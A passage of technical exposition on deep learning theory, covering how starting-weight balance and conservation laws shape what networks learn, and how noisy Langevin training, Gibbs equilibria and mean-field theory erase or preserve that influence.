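Other symmetries give other conserved quantities. A normalisation layer cancels the size of the weights that feed it, so gradient flow can change the direction of those weights but not their length. In a softmax classifier, adding the same number to every output leaves the probabilities unchanged, so the sum of the final layer's weights over all classes is constant. Linear networks have more symmetry than ReLU networks because the next layer can undo any invertible mixing of the hidden neurons. For neighbouring weight matrices W₁ and W₂, every entry of W₁W₁ᵀ − W₂ᵀW₂ is therefore constant, as *Gradient Flow Equations for Deep Linear Neural Networks*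 (2025) sets out. With ten hidden neurons, this gives up to 55 distinct conserved quantities, compared with ten in a ReLU network.

*On Parameter Symmetries and Conservation Laws in Gradient Flow* (2026) defines a conservation law as a function of the weights that stays constant during training for every dataset and every choice of starting weights. Equivalently, the function's gradient is perpendicular to every direction in which some dataset could move the weights. *Abide by the Law and Follow the Flow* (2023) turns this condition into a procedure for counting an architecture's independent laws.

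In the density picture of a wide hidden layer, gradient flow preserves each neuron's balance λ, and therefore the whole distribution of balances over the neurons. This helps explain why the starting laws A and B in the section on the density of neurons led to different functions despite having equal variances. Under law A, every neuron has λ = −1. Under law B, λ is −2 for 99 per cent of the neurons and 98 for the rest. The average balances agree because the variances do, but the distributions of balances differ, so gradient flow can never make the two distributions of weights the same.

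### Two weights

The smallest example is f = a·w·x with one training example, x = 1, whose label is 1. The loss is ½(1 − aw)². With β = aw, gradient flow gives

da/dt = (1 − β)w, dw/dt = (1 − β)a, and so dβ/dt = (a² + w²)(1 − β).

Since (a² + w²)² = (a² − w²)² + 4a²w², the sum of squares depends only on λ and β:

dβ/dt = √(λ² + 4β²) (1 − β).

This is a closed equation for β that depends on the starting weights through β(0) and the constant λ. The square root is the tangent kernel.

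Suppose β starts at 0.01. If λ = 0, both weights start at 0.1, and the solution is β = 1/(1 + 99e^(−2t)). β rises slowly at first, then quickly, and reaches 0.5 after ½ ln 99 ≈ 2.3 units of time. If λ = 10, the weights start at about 3.16 and 0.003. The square root stays close to 10, so the error decays almost exactly as e^(−10t), and β reaches 0.5 after about 0.07 units.

A smaller learning rate could make the two networks train at the same speed, but they would still learn in different ways. By the time the error is zero, the balanced network's kernel has grown from 0.02 to 2, while the unbalanced network's has grown by only 2 per cent. The unbalanced network is in the fixed-feature regime even though its starting output is tiny.

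Balance also affects the order in which a network learns. *Investigating the Early Signatures of Feature Learning in Deep Linear Networks* (Bhandarkar and Hanin, 2026) cites a result of Saxe and colleagues (2014) that linear networks with suitably decoupled starting weights learn the strongest patterns in the data first. In the two-layer case, each pattern obeys the equation above with its own strength σ in place of the target 1. From β = 0.01 and λ = 0, a pattern with σ = 4 is half learned after 0.75 units of time, and one with σ = 1 after 2.3. With λ = 10, both take about 0.07, so the network learns them at about the same time.

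Adding layers lengthens the slow start. For a product of L equal weights, the equation becomes dβ/dt = Lβ^(2−2/L)(1 − β), and the time β takes to grow from 0.01 to 0.5 rises from 2.3 at L = 2 to about 3.8 at L = 3. In a deep linear network, the learned function also determines how strongly the first layer responds to each input direction if all layers start balanced, but not if they start unbalanced. *On the Neural Feature Ansatz for Deep Neural Networks* (Tansley, Massart and Cartis, 2025) proves that in the balanced case W₁ᵀW₁ = (JᵀJ)^(1/L) at all times, where W₁ is the first weight matrix and J is the product of all L matrices.

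### The same starting function, three different results

With one input, λ and −λ have the same effect. The sign matters once w has several components, because training must then turn w as well as lengthen it. Kunin, Raventós and colleagues (2024), in *Get rich quick*, solved this case exactly for a single linear neuron. The function is f(x) = β·x with β = aw, and the equations give

dβ/dt = (a²I + wwᵀ) ⟨e x⟩.

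An error in the direction of β shrinks at a rate proportional to a² + |w|², and an error perpendicular to β shrinks at a rate proportional to a². Kunin and colleagues call a start with λ > 0 upstream, because the earlier layer then learns faster, and a start with λ < 0 downstream.

A model with two inputs and a single training example, x₁ = (1, 0) with label 1, shows the effect on the learned function. In all three cases, β starts at (0.007, 0.007). Training never changes the second component of w, so the output at the new input x₂ = (0, 1) changes only because a changes.

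| Start | λ | Rate along β, when β has length 1 | Rate across β | a before and after training | Final output at x₂ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Upstream | 10 | 10.2 | 10.1 | 3.16, 3.18 | 0.007 |
| Balanced | 0 | 2 | 1 | 0.1, 1.0 | 0.07 |
| Downstream | −10 | 10.2 | 0.1 | 0.003, 0.44 | 0.98 |

All three neurons compute the same function before training and fit the example perfectly afterwards. The upstream neuron ends close to the shortest β that fits. The downstream neuron can hardly change the direction of β, so it fits the example by lengthening β. Kunin and colleagues prove more generally that, as the starting function shrinks to zero, upstream and balanced neurons reach the shortest β that fits the data, but for a strongly downstream neuron a term that preserves the starting direction outweighs the minimisation of length.

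If a downstream neuron must turn to fit the data, it turns at a rate of about 1/|λ|. Training then has a quick first phase with a nearly constant kernel and a long second phase in which the feature changes. A wide linear network can avoid the second phase because its neurons start in many directions. Kunin and colleagues find that when the network has at least as many neurons as inputs and as outputs, training is lazy if the λ are all large and positive or all large and negative, and rich if they are all near zero.

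Unequal learning rates have a similar effect. If the outgoing and incoming weights have learning rates η_a and η_w, the conserved quantity is η_w a² − η_a|w|². Raising the first layer's learning rate can therefore turn a balanced initialization into an upstream one.

### From sparse to least-squares solutions

The dependence on the start is easiest to see in a diagonal linear network, where each input has its own weights and no others. Woodworth, Gunasekar and colleagues (2020), in *Kernel and Rich Regimes in Overparametrized Models*, solved the balanced case, and Azulay and colleagues extended the solution to unbalanced layers. Their network is

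f(x) = Σⱼ βⱼxⱼ, with βⱼ = uⱼvⱼ − u′ⱼv′ⱼ.

The second pair of weights starts as a copy of the first, so the starting function is zero. Let Rⱼ be the correlation ⟨e xⱼ⟩ added up over training time. Gradient flow multiplies uⱼ + vⱼ by e^(Rⱼ) and uⱼ − vⱼ by e^(−Rⱼ), and does the reverse in the second pair. Combining the four gives

βⱼ = sⱼ sinh(2Rⱼ), where sⱼ = uⱼ² + vⱼ² at the start.

The number sⱼ is also a conserved quantity, since uⱼu′ⱼ + vⱼv′ⱼ starts at this value and never changes.

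The list of all the Rⱼ is a weighted sum of the training inputs. At the end of training, therefore, the list of values arcsinh(βⱼ/sⱼ) is such a sum too. This is exactly the condition for β to minimise

Q(β) = Σⱼ [βⱼ arcsinh(βⱼ/sⱼ) − √(βⱼ² + sⱼ²) + sⱼ]

among all β that fit the training data. Nobody added this penalty to the loss. It is a consequence of gradient flow and the starting weights.

If every sⱼ is large, each term is close to βⱼ²/(2sⱼ). When the sⱼ are also equal, training finds the solution with the smallest sum of squares βⱼ², which spreads the weight over many inputs. If the sⱼ are very small, Q becomes proportional to the sum of the absolute values |βⱼ|. Minimising that sum favours sparse solutions, in which most of the βⱼ are zero.

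For example, suppose the only training input is (2, 1), with label 2. The least-squares solution is β = (0.80, 0.40) and the sparse one is (1, 0). Training from s = 10 leads to (0.80, 0.40), s = 1 to (0.81, 0.38), s = 0.01 to (0.97, 0.07) and s = 0.0001 to (1.00, 0.01).

The sparse limit can require much smaller starting weights when the inputs are nearly interchangeable. If the training input is (1, 0.9), for example, s has to be about 2 × 10⁻²⁰ before β₂ falls to 1 per cent of β₁. Woodworth and colleagues show that two-layer diagonal networks can need exponentially small starting weights to approximate the sparse solution, whereas moderately large ones are enough for the least-squares solution. With three or more layers, the weights don't have to be nearly as small to approximate the sparse solution.

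The choice matters when few inputs are relevant. If r of d inputs affect the label, the number of examples needed is proportional to r log d for the sparse solution and to d for the least-squares solution. Azulay and colleagues simulated this with 1,000 inputs, 5 of them relevant, and 100 examples. Small balanced starts gave a low test error. With more unequal starting layers, the error stayed high even when the starting products uⱼvⱼ were very small.

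This follows from the identity for the two-weight model, which gives s = √(λ² + 4α²), where α is the starting size of the product |uv|. Shrinking α therefore makes s small only if the layers are also balanced. With α = 0.001, s is 0.002 when λ = 0 and 10 when λ = 10. Woodworth and colleagues had found that the relative sizes of the starting weights do not matter in the small-start limit. Their result does not conflict with that of Azulay and colleagues, because they compared different inputs in networks whose two layers were equal.

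A wide version of this network, with k independent pairs of random weights for each input, needs no duplicate copy because the starting products largely cancel while the squares add up. If all the weights have variance v and k is large, s tends to kv and the starting outputs tend to zero. Only the variance and the width then matter, not the shape of the starting distribution, even though the features move. This is also why a wide network can be lazy with a vanishing starting output, as Woodworth and colleagues prove for this model.

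In the lazy regime, gradient flow finds the fitting weights nearest to the start, but it does not do so in general. Woodworth and colleagues calculated the penalty that would apply if it always did. This penalty has the same two limits as Q but differs in between, and it approaches the sparse limit much faster than Q does.

The preference for sparse solutions comes from the diagonal architecture. In a fully connected linear network with one output, Azulay and colleagues prove that vanishing starting weights lead to the least-squares solution instead, although the kernel changes greatly during training. The solution also depends on the loss function. In classification, the outputs can keep growing, so βⱼ/sⱼ eventually becomes large. *Implicit Bias in Deep Linear Classification* (2020) shows that long enough training then leads to the rich solution from any starting scale, but Azulay and colleagues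 note that the loss must first become unrealistically small, even in toy problems.

### Unbalanced ReLU networks

Large positive balances make training lazy in a linear network, but they can have the opposite effect in a ReLU network. When a neuron's outgoing weight is large and its incoming weight vector w is tiny, a small change in w is enough to fit the data but can rotate w through a large angle. This rotation doesn't affect the kernel for a linear neuron, but it changes which inputs activate a ReLU neuron, so the kernel can change a lot while the weights barely move.

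Kunin and colleagues tested this with a wide ReLU student and a narrow ReLU teacher, varying the overall size of the starting function and the balance separately. When the overall size was small, students with an upstream start turned quickly towards the teacher's directions, and those with a downstream start did not. With 100 inputs, the small upstream starts gave the lowest test loss. These results agree with the phase diagram of Luo and colleagues, in which the lazy region is larger when the outgoing weights start much smaller than the incoming ones.

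They then tested the idea on networks that the theory does not cover by shrinking the first layer's starting weights. In networks without normalisation, they also enlarged the last layer's starting weights to compensate. This made the first-layer filters of an image network more like edge detectors and reduced the number of examples needed to learn an artificial task with hierarchical structure. In a one-layer transformer learning modular arithmetic, shrinking only the embedding, which contains less than 6 per cent of the weights, made the network generalise much sooner. The experiments are good evidence that relative scale matters in practice, but weaker evidence that a conservation law explains this, since the law is only approximate in these networks.

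Wang (2026), in *Hidden Gauge Controls Feature Specialization in ReLU Networks*, isolates the effect of balance more cleanly. The teacher is a single ReLU neuron, and all the student neurons start with the same direction and the same contribution to the output. Wang's main example has eight student neurons, each starting with a|w| = 1/8. If all eight have the same balance, they stay identical as they turn towards the teacher and end with equal shares of the output.

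Wang then gives one neuron a balance of +32 and the other seven a balance of −32. This changes no neuron's starting output, because it only shifts size between the neuron's incoming and outgoing weights. For the same error, the products a|w| of all eight neurons change at the same initial rate, but the neuron with balance +32 turns about 65,000 times as fast as the others. It reaches the teacher's direction, and the error vanishes before the others have turned appreciably. Their outgoing weights then shrink to zero, while their incoming weights keep a length of about √32 ≈ 5.7.

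Wang proves this outcome for Gaussian inputs, a starting angle of at most 60 degrees, and balances above a threshold that grows with the number of students. For balances of size D, the chosen neuron reaches the teacher in a time proportional to 1/D, and the others afterwards turn through a total angle of at most order 1/D².

In experiments, the result also holds when the neurons are not duplicates. In a test with two teacher neurons, ten inputs and eight student neurons with different directions, Wang moved the two positive balances from students 1 and 4 to students 2 and 3. The features moved with them in all 20 random repetitions at each tested value of D. When both students with positive balances started nearer to the same teacher neuron, other students sometimes kept part of the second feature, so the starting directions still matter.

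Both of Wang's one-teacher networks learn the teacher's function exactly, so their starting weights are equivalent by the definition in the first section, even though one network spreads the feature over eight neurons and the other stores it in one. When there are too few examples to determine the function, as in the table above, the balance between layers can also change which function the network learns.

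Ordinary random weights would produce a milder contrast. If the outgoing weight has variance 1 and the many incoming weights have variances that add up to 1, |w|² is close to 1 while a² varies, so λ has mean zero and a standard deviation of about 1.4. Some neurons would still have an advantage over others, but one smaller than a factor of 65,000. Kunin and colleagues leave to future work how this distribution of balances affects networks of finite width.

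### How training wears the balance away

Weight decay of strength μ adds −μa to da/dt and −μw to dw/dt. (The section on deep networks wrote λ for this strength.) The balance then obeys dλ/dt = −2μλ, so

λ(t) = λ(0) e^(−2μt).

Weight decay shrinks the balance between layers without changing its sign, and Tansley and colleagues quote the same formula for the matrix version in linear networks. With a learning rate of 0.1 and weight decay μ = 0.0005, the balance halves about every 6,900 steps. *Grokking on the Weight-Decay Clock* (2026) explains that weight decay is the only restoring force in directions that leave the predictions on the training data unchanged, so changes in those directions are slow.

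A network may fit its data long before this happens. In the two-weight model with λ = 10 and μ = 0.01, β reaches 0.5 before the balance has shrunk by 0.2 per cent. But continued training can erase the effect on the learned function. In the example with x₁ and x₂, the training data contribute no gradient to the second component of w, so weight decay eventually shrinks both that component and the output at x₂ to zero from all three starts.

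Finite steps break the law even without weight decay. In the two-weight model, a step of size η changes a to a + ηew and w to w + ηea, and multiplying out gives

λ → λ(1 − η²e²).

If the error goes to zero, the balance shrinks only slightly over the whole of training, by about 0.05 per cent when starting from λ = 10 with η = 0.01. Wang similarly proves that for small enough steps, the total drift stays too small to change which neuron learns the feature. But if noisy labels keep the typical error at 0.1, a learning rate of 0.1 removes one part in 10,000 of the balance at every step, which again halves it in about 6,900 steps.

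With several inputs, noise need not lead to λ = 0. For a linear neuron with d independent inputs of variance one, and errors that are pure label noise of variance σ², the average change in λ per step is η²σ²(|w|² − d·a²). This pushes the neuron towards incoming weights whose total squared size is d times that of the outgoing weight. (The next section explains when noise makes the rest of the start irrelevant as well.)

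Measurements on larger networks support the view that the conserved quantities change slowly during training. *Conservation Laws for Modern Neural Architectures* (2026) tracked them in networks trained on images and text, and found that deviations from exact conservation grew with the learning rate but stayed bounded. *Neural Mechanics* (2020) derived equations for these quantities that include weight decay, momentum, finite steps and gradient noise, and tested them on VGG-16, a convolutional network, trained on the small photographs of Tiny ImageNet. The predictions matched the measurements almost perfectly at typical settings.

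Momentum, which keeps the weights moving in their recent direction, also makes the balance drift whenever a and w move at different speeds. *Keep the Momentum* (2024) finds that some quantities are still conserved, but they depend on the weights' velocities and on time as well as on the weights.

### Adaptive optimisers

Most large networks are trained with Adam or a similar optimiser, which divides the step for each weight by a running measure of the size of that weight's gradient. This generally breaks the balance law, because the steps for a and w are divided by different amounts. In an idealised Adam without memory, each weight moves at a constant speed in the direction given by the sign of its gradient. In the two-weight model, |a| and |w| then grow at the same rate, so the conserved quantity is |a| − |w|. The run that starts with λ = 10 ends with λ ≈ 11.8.

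*Transformative or Conservative?* (2025) searched numerically for conservation laws of this idealised Adam in two-layer linear networks and found none, except with one input, one neuron and one output. It found similar results for attention layers. *The Loss Does Not See the Basis, but Adam Does* (2026) proves that when updates rescale each weight's gradient separately, the balance matrix stays constant if all the scales are equal, and otherwise can drift at a rate limited by how unequal they are.

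Drift does not necessarily harm learning. The same paper compared optimisers on recovering a low-rank matrix. The weights started at size 0.001, so any large imbalance at the end must have built up during training. Muon and Shampoo, two optimisers that rescale whole weight matrices, ended far less balanced than gradient descent, but Muon still recovered the matrix almost exactly.

Some other update rules also conserve a balance. Mirror flow applies the gradient to a transformed copy of the weights, and *Implicit Bias of Mirror Flow in Homogeneous Neural Networks* (2026) derives a modified balance that mirror flow conserves. An optimiser can also be designed to respect the rescaling symmetry exactly. Two networks that differ only in the relative scale of their neurons' weights then still differ only in that way after each step. Wang points out that the two networks compute the same function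 as each other throughout training. The starting balance therefore has no effect on what they learn.

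## Training with noise: when the starting weights are forgotten

Gradient flow preserves many features of the starting weights, and weight decay removes some of them slowly. If one also adds random noise to every weight at every step, training eventually erases all of them. The weights then follow a probability distribution that depends on the data, the architecture, the noise and the weight decay, but not on the starting weights.

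### Langevin training and the Gibbs distribution

Langevin training is gradient descent on the whole training set with weight decay and Gaussian noise of equal strength in every direction. One step of size η changes the list of all weights θ by

Δθ = −η(∇L + μθ) + √(2λη) ξ,

where L is half the sum of the squared errors, μ is the strength of the weight decay and ξ is a list of fresh standard normal numbers. In this section λ is the temperature, which sets the strength of the noise. The factor √η makes the noise add a variance of 2λ per unit of time at any step size.

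For small steps, one can follow the probability density p(θ) of the weights over many runs. Let E = L + μ|θ|²/2. The gradient carries probability downhill on E, and the noise spreads it from crowded regions to emptier ones. Together they produce the current

J = −p∇E − λ∇p.

The density stops changing if this current is zero everywhere. That requires ∇ log p = −∇E/λ, so

p(θ) = e^(−E(θ)/λ)/Z,

where the constant Z makes the probabilities add up to one. This is the Gibbs distribution. Under mild conditions it is the only steady state, and training approaches it from any starting law.

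In the linear model f(x) = β·x from the first section, with the single training example x₁ = (1, 0) and label 1, gradient flow preserves the starting value of the second component of β. In noisy training, that starting value shrinks as e^(−μt), while the noise builds up a variance of (λ/μ)(1 − e^(−2μt)). With λ = μ = 0.001, 1 per cent of the starting value remains after 4,600 units of time, and the variance is then 1. The first component settles near 1 after about five units, so the loss levels off roughly a thousand times sooner than the starting value fades.

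### A weight variance returns as a prior

The Gibbs distribution is a product of two factors:

p(θ) ∝ e^(−μ|θ|²/(2λ)) · e^(−Σₘeₘ²/(2λ)), where eₘ is the error on example m.

The first factor is a Gaussian with variance λ/μ for each weight. The second is the probability of the observed labels if they contained Gaussian noise of variance λ. Ringel (2025), in *Field theory approach to DNNs, a potential common language*, interprets the product using Bayes's rule. The first factor is the prior, which is the distribution of the weights before any data, and the product is the posterior, which is their distribution given the data. Göring, Nam and colleagues (2025), in *A Simple Mean Field Model of Feature Learning*, interpret it the same way, but with a separate weight decay, and hence prior variance, for each layer.

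The equilibrium therefore depends on a weight variance again, but the training procedure sets that variance. If the starting weights have variance 1 and λ/μ is 0.1, the equilibrium is that of a network with prior variance 0.1. The shape of the starting distribution also has no effect on the equilibrium. The prior is Gaussian because weight decay penalises squared weights, whereas a penalty on absolute values would give a prior with heavier tails. Without any penalty there is usually no equilibrium, because the noise pushes the weights ever further in directions that leave the loss unchanged.

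At equilibrium, the weights of a single run are a random draw from the posterior, and they keep changing. Two runs can therefore learn different functions, but the differences no longer depend on their starting weights.

### The free energy of a wide layer

For one wide hidden layer with a factor of 1/N in front of the sum, noise adds a diffusion term to the transport equation for the density ρ of neurons:

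∂ρ/∂t = ∇·(ρ∇Ψ) + λ∇²ρ.

The potential Ψ now includes the penalty μ|θ|²/2, where θ stands for the weights of one neuron. This equation always lowers the free energy

F(ρ) = loss(ρ) + (μ/2)∫|θ|²ρ dθ + λ∫ρ log ρ dθ.

The last term is the temperature times the negative of the entropy, and it favours densities that are spread out. Since the loss is convex in ρ and the entropy term is strictly convex, F has a single minimum ρ*, which satisfies

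ρ*(θ) = e^(−Ψ(θ; ρ*)/λ)/Z.

Each neuron follows a Gibbs distribution in a field that all the neurons create, so the density must be self-consistent. Individual neurons keep moving at equilibrium, but their average does not fluctuate in the wide limit, so in this case every run ends with the same function.

Two papers independently proved a rate of convergence: Nitanda, Wu and Suzuki (2022), in *Convex Analysis of the Mean Field Langevin Dynamics*, and Chizat (2022), in *Mean-Field Langevin Dynamics*. Their bound is

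F(ρ_t) − F(ρ*) ≤ e^(−2αλt) (F(ρ₀) − F(ρ*)).

The proof compares ρ_t with p_t = e^(−Ψ(θ; ρ_t)/λ)/Z, the distribution the neurons would settle into if the field stopped changing at time t. The free energy falls at a rate of λ² times the average of |∇ log(ρ_t/p_t)|² over the neurons. The assumed log-Sobolev inequality, with constant α, makes this average at least 2α times the relative entropy of ρ_t and p_t, a standard measure of how much two distributions differ. Convexity makes λ times that relative entropy at least as large as the excess free energy F(ρ_t) − F(ρ*). The excess therefore shrinks exponentially, at a rate of at least 2αλ. Because the excess also limits the relative entropy of ρ_t and ρ*, the density converges to ρ* whatever distribution it started from.

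The earlier *Mean-Field Langevin Dynamics and Energy Landscape of Neural Networks* (2019) proved convergence under mild conditions, but proved an exponential rate only when the neurons interact weakly. For finite networks, *Uniform-in-N log-Sobolev inequality for the mean-field Langevin dynamics with convex energy* (2024) gives a log-Sobolev inequality whose constant does not get worse as the number of neurons grows. The result covers some ReLU networks.

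### How long forgetting can take

Without data, Ψ would contain only the penalty, α would be μ/λ, and the excess would decay at the rate 2μ. The data add hills and valleys to Ψ. If their contribution differs by at most B between its highest and lowest points, a standard estimate guarantees only

α ≥ (μ/λ) e^(−B/λ).

With B = 1 and μ = 0.01, the guaranteed decay time 1/(2αλ) is about 140 at λ = 1, about 1.1 million at λ = 0.1, and about 10⁴⁵ at λ = 0.01.

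The exponential comes from neurons crossing ridges. At low temperature, a neuron in one valley of Ψ needs a rare run of favourable kicks to reach another, and the chance of this falls exponentially with the ridge's height divided by λ. Weak noise lets neurons change valleys, which noiseless training does not, but they may do so too slowly to stop the starting law from determining the result when training ends.

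In practice, networks may forget their starting weights much faster than the bound guarantees. Nitanda and colleagues trained a tanh network with 1,000 neurons on 1,000 examples with five inputs each, at λ = 0.01, and the free energy came close to its minimum by the end of training. They could check this without knowing the minimum, because λ times the relative entropy of ρ_t and p_t equals the gap between F(ρ_t) and a lower bound on the minimum that they could estimate.

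Gradually lowering the temperature would combine fast mixing at first with a low loss at the end. Chizat proves that the density reaches the lowest possible loss if the temperature λ falls as c/log t, with c large enough. Halving the temperature then requires squaring the training time, so a temperature reached after 1,000 units of time is halved after a total of a million units and halved again after 10¹².

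The loss can fall much sooner than this. In *Global Convergence in Deep Networks via the Second Law of Thermodynamics*, Tsipory, Gaash and colleagues (2026) study deep networks of finite width, with weight decay chosen so that the prior equals the starting law. They prove that the expected training loss falls exponentially to a floor, at a rate that does not depend on the temperature. They use a version of the second law of thermodynamics to bound how far the distribution of the weights can move from the starting law. Individual weights can move far from their starting values, but typical properties of random weights persist, including a tangent kernel that lets the network fit every example. The theorem requires smooth activations and a width that grows at least in proportion to the number of examples divided by the temperature. It does not establish how soon the network forgets its starting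 draw, which could take far longer than fitting the data, as it does in the linear example.

### Wide Bayesian networks with fixed or rescaled kernels

If the factor in front of the sum is 1/√N and the number of examples P stays fixed, each neuron feels the data less and less as the network widens. Göring and colleagues prove that the neurons' distribution then tends to the prior. The posterior over functions is that of a Gaussian process, with mean

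f(x) = Q(x, X)(Q + λI)⁻¹ y,

where Q is the covariance of the outputs of random networks drawn from the prior.

This resembles the fixed-feature solution for gradient flow, but Q replaces the tangent kernel and the starting function no longer appears. In the earlier ReLU example, the label at x₁ is 2 and the new input is 60 degrees away. At very low temperature and with prior variances of 1, the posterior at the new input has mean 1.22 and standard deviation 0.56. Gradient flow from random starts of the same variance gives mean 0.94 and standard deviation 0.57. The means differ because the tangent kernel also includes a term for training the incoming weights.

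In practice the width and the number of examples are often comparable, as Ariosto (2024), in *Statistical Physics of Deep Neural Networks*, points out. When the two grow together, the data can change the kernel, though for fully connected networks with the 1/√N factor the change is essentially one of scale. A network with one linear hidden layer shows why. Given its outgoing weights a, the output is exactly Gaussian with covariance s x·x′, where s = |a|²/N. For a prior variance of one, s is close to 1 before training. At low temperature, the most probable value after training satisfies

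N(s − 1) = yᵀQ⁻¹y/s − P.

If P = N and the labels have four times the variance that the prior predicts, s is 2. If P is only N/100, s is about 1.03, so the network is close to the Gaussian-process limit.

Rescaling the kernel from Q to sQ in the formula for the mean is the same as dividing the temperature by s. It cannot make the network favour one direction of the input space over another. Ariosto also relates networks in this regime to Student's t-processes, which are Gaussian processes with a random overall scale.

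### Adaptive kernels

The kernel can change shape if the outgoing weights have a much smaller prior variance v, as they do with a factor of 1/N in front of the sum. Rubin, Seroussi and Ringel (2023), in *Grokking as a First Order Phase Transition in Two Layer Networks*, use a theory of this kind. Let tₘ be the average remaining error on example m divided by λ. In the wide limit the neurons are independent, and the incoming weights w of each have the density

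p(w) ∝ prior(w) · exp[(v/2)(Σₘ tₘ φ(w·xₘ))²].

The second factor comes from averaging over the neuron's outgoing weight. It raises the probability of neurons whose activity correlates, positively or negatively, with the remaining error. These neurons determine a new kernel, which determines the average output, which in turn determines the errors tₘ. One repeats these steps until the kernel and errors stop changing.

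A weak second factor only stretches the Gaussian prior in useful directions, but a strong enough one can split the distribution into separate clumps, so that some neurons represent a feature and others do not.

### A phase transition in modular addition

Rubin and colleagues apply this theory to addition modulo a prime number p, in which the sum starts again from zero when it reaches p. They use p = 401 and 1,000 hidden neurons. The input has 802 components, two of which are 1 and mark the numbers being added, n and m. The network has one output for each possible answer.

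Each neuron squares its pre-activation, which is the sum of one weight for n and one for m, so the result contains the product of the two weights. If the weights for both numbers form waves of the same frequency, this product contains a wave in n + m, which is the kind of feature the task needs.

The symmetries of the task simplify the theory greatly. The average error is always a multiple r of the target, and waves of different frequencies separate. If Φ is the squared strength of a wave in both halves of a neuron's weights, its probability is proportional to e^(−p·c(Φ)), with

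c(Φ) = Φ − u r²Φ² + gΦ³/3.

The first term comes from the prior. The second, with u proportional to 1/λ², favors neuron weights that reduce the error. The third comes from an extra penalty of strength g that keeps the weights finite. Rubin and colleagues chose this penalty mainly for convenience and obtained similar results with a more natural one.

Near Φ = 0, the penalty Φ always exceeds the reward, so a weak wave brings no net benefit. But as the temperature falls, a second minimum appears at large Φ and deepens until it is as low as the first. Neurons then jump from one minimum to the other without settling in between. This is a first-order phase transition, like the condensation of vapour, in which droplets and vapour coexist.

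The calculation gives three phases. Above λ ≈ 0.227, almost no neuron has a wave. Between 0.227 and 0.175, only some neurons have one. As more neurons acquire waves, r falls from 1 to about 0.7, which weakens the reward and keeps the two valleys level. Below 0.175, almost every neuron has a wave.

This is a model of grokking, in which a network fits its training data long before it suddenly starts to answer new questions correctly. *Why Do You Grok?* (2024) proves that, because modular addition is symmetric, networks with a fixed kernel need a constant fraction of all possible sums to learn the task. A network without waves therefore mostly memorises. The calculation by Rubin and colleagues uses all 160,801 sums as training data, so it describes the change of features but not the gap between training and test accuracy. It also varies the temperature at equilibrium, and does not predict when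 grokking happens during a training run.

The evidence for the modular-addition theory is mostly qualitative. The predicted waves agree with the cosine-shaped weights that Gromov found in trained networks in 2023. Vaintrob and Greenspan say that experiments have verified the theory to extremely high precision, but in their main text, Rubin and colleagues make the detailed comparison for a different task, in which the label is a linear function of one hidden direction plus a small cubic term.

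For that task they trained 200 networks at each size, starting with 700 neurons, 150 inputs and 3,000 examples. A sharp transition developed near λ = 0.18, as the theory predicts, and the agreement improved as they scaled up the networks. Because the linear term had already revealed the hidden direction, the networks were able to learn the cubic term from about a hundredth of the roughly 500,000 examples that the Gaussian process would need.

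### Why the simplest theory underestimates feature learning

Göring and colleagues tested an even simpler mean-field theory on a parity task, using a network of 512 ReLU neurons. Each input has 35 components, and the label is the product of four of them. In the theory, every neuron is an independent draw from one distribution, which depends on the average output of all the neurons.

The theory predicts roughly how many examples the network needs before it begins to learn features. Beyond that number, the error of Langevin-trained networks falls much faster than the theory predicts.

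Göring and colleagues attribute the difference to competition between neurons. A neuron slightly better aligned with the relevant inputs receives a larger gradient and aligns further. This reduces the error that drives the other neurons, and weight decay then shrinks their weights. In one trained network, only 9 of the 512 neurons came to correlate strongly with the target. A theory that gives every neuron the same average environment largely fails to capture this effect.

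Göring and colleagues' remedy keeps the neurons independent but gives the weights from each input j an adjustable prior variance. In a wide network, this variance is close to the current average of wⱼ² over the neurons. When the weights from a relevant input grow, their prior variance therefore grows too, which lets them grow further, while the weights from irrelevant inputs shrink. The revised theory closely reproduced the measured errors across different noise levels and amounts of data. They also prove that, for d inputs, it removes a factor of 1/√d from the highest noise variance at which learning begins. This factor is about 1/6 for 35 inputs.

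The adjustable variance stands in for interactions between neurons, which produce the same effect in actual Langevin training, where the prior is fixed. It also suits tasks in which only a few inputs matter. The good agreement is therefore strong evidence that input selection was the missing effect in these tasks, but weaker evidence that the same correction would work elsewhere.

### Width and data growing together

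Two papers from 2025 treat a harder limit, in which the width is proportional to the input dimension d and the number of examples is proportional to d², so there are about as many examples as weights. A teacher network with random weights supplies the labels, and the student is a Bayesian network whose prior is the distribution used to generate the teacher's weights.

In *Statistical mechanics of extensive-width Bayesian neural networks near interpolation*, Barbier, Camilli and colleagues (2025) find that, with one hidden layer and few examples, the student learns only combinations of the teacher's weights. In this phase, its error does not depend on the shape of the prior over weights, and simulations with coin-flip and Gaussian weights match the same prediction. With more data, the student's neurons specialise and the shape of the prior begins to matter. The student needs the fewest examples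 to learn the teacher neurons with the largest outgoing weights.

Barbier, Camilli and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical physics of deep learning*, extend the theory to deeper networks, where this specialisation starts in the first layer and moves upwards. They also compare a Bayesian network with 75 hidden neurons and 150 inputs with a model that has about 34,000 fixed random features, roughly three times the number of weights in the network. With enough data, the Bayesian network has a lower error than the random-feature model.

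These predictions assume equilibrium, which training may not reach. The group obtained the best error in that comparison by starting its sampling algorithm close to the teacher. For some teachers with Gaussian weights and one hidden layer, Adam and a standard Bayesian sampler both appear to need a time that grows exponentially with d to find the specialised solution. With coin-flip weights, another sampler got stuck in a worse state. In all these cases, the starting weights do not matter at equilibrium, but they can determine whether the student specialises within a realistic training time.

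### Gradient noise is not a temperature

The noise of ordinary stochastic gradient descent corresponds only loosely to temperature because it varies with direction and with the weights, as the first section explained. *Stochastic Gradient Descent in the Saddle-to-Saddle Regime of Deep Linear Networks* (2026) notes that the loss of a neural network also has many flat directions, which are another obstacle to a Gibbs distribution.

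In the linear example at the start of this section, gradient noise never acts on the second component of β, so weight decay shrinks that component to zero instead of it reaching variance λ/μ. More generally, a network that fits every example exactly has zero gradient on every example, so the noise vanishes before it can erase the influence of the starting weights.

If some error remains, for instance because of noisy labels, the weights keep fluctuating. Suppose the loss has curvature h in some direction and the noise adds a variance of 2D per unit of time. For small steps, the weights then fluctuate with variance D/h. In Langevin training, D is λ in every direction, so at λ = 0.01 the variance is 0.01 for h = 1 and 0.0001 for h = 100. Huang and Deng note that gradient noise tends to be stronger in directions of high curvature. If D were exactly 0.01h, the variance would be 0.01 in both directions,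 and no single temperature could reproduce this.

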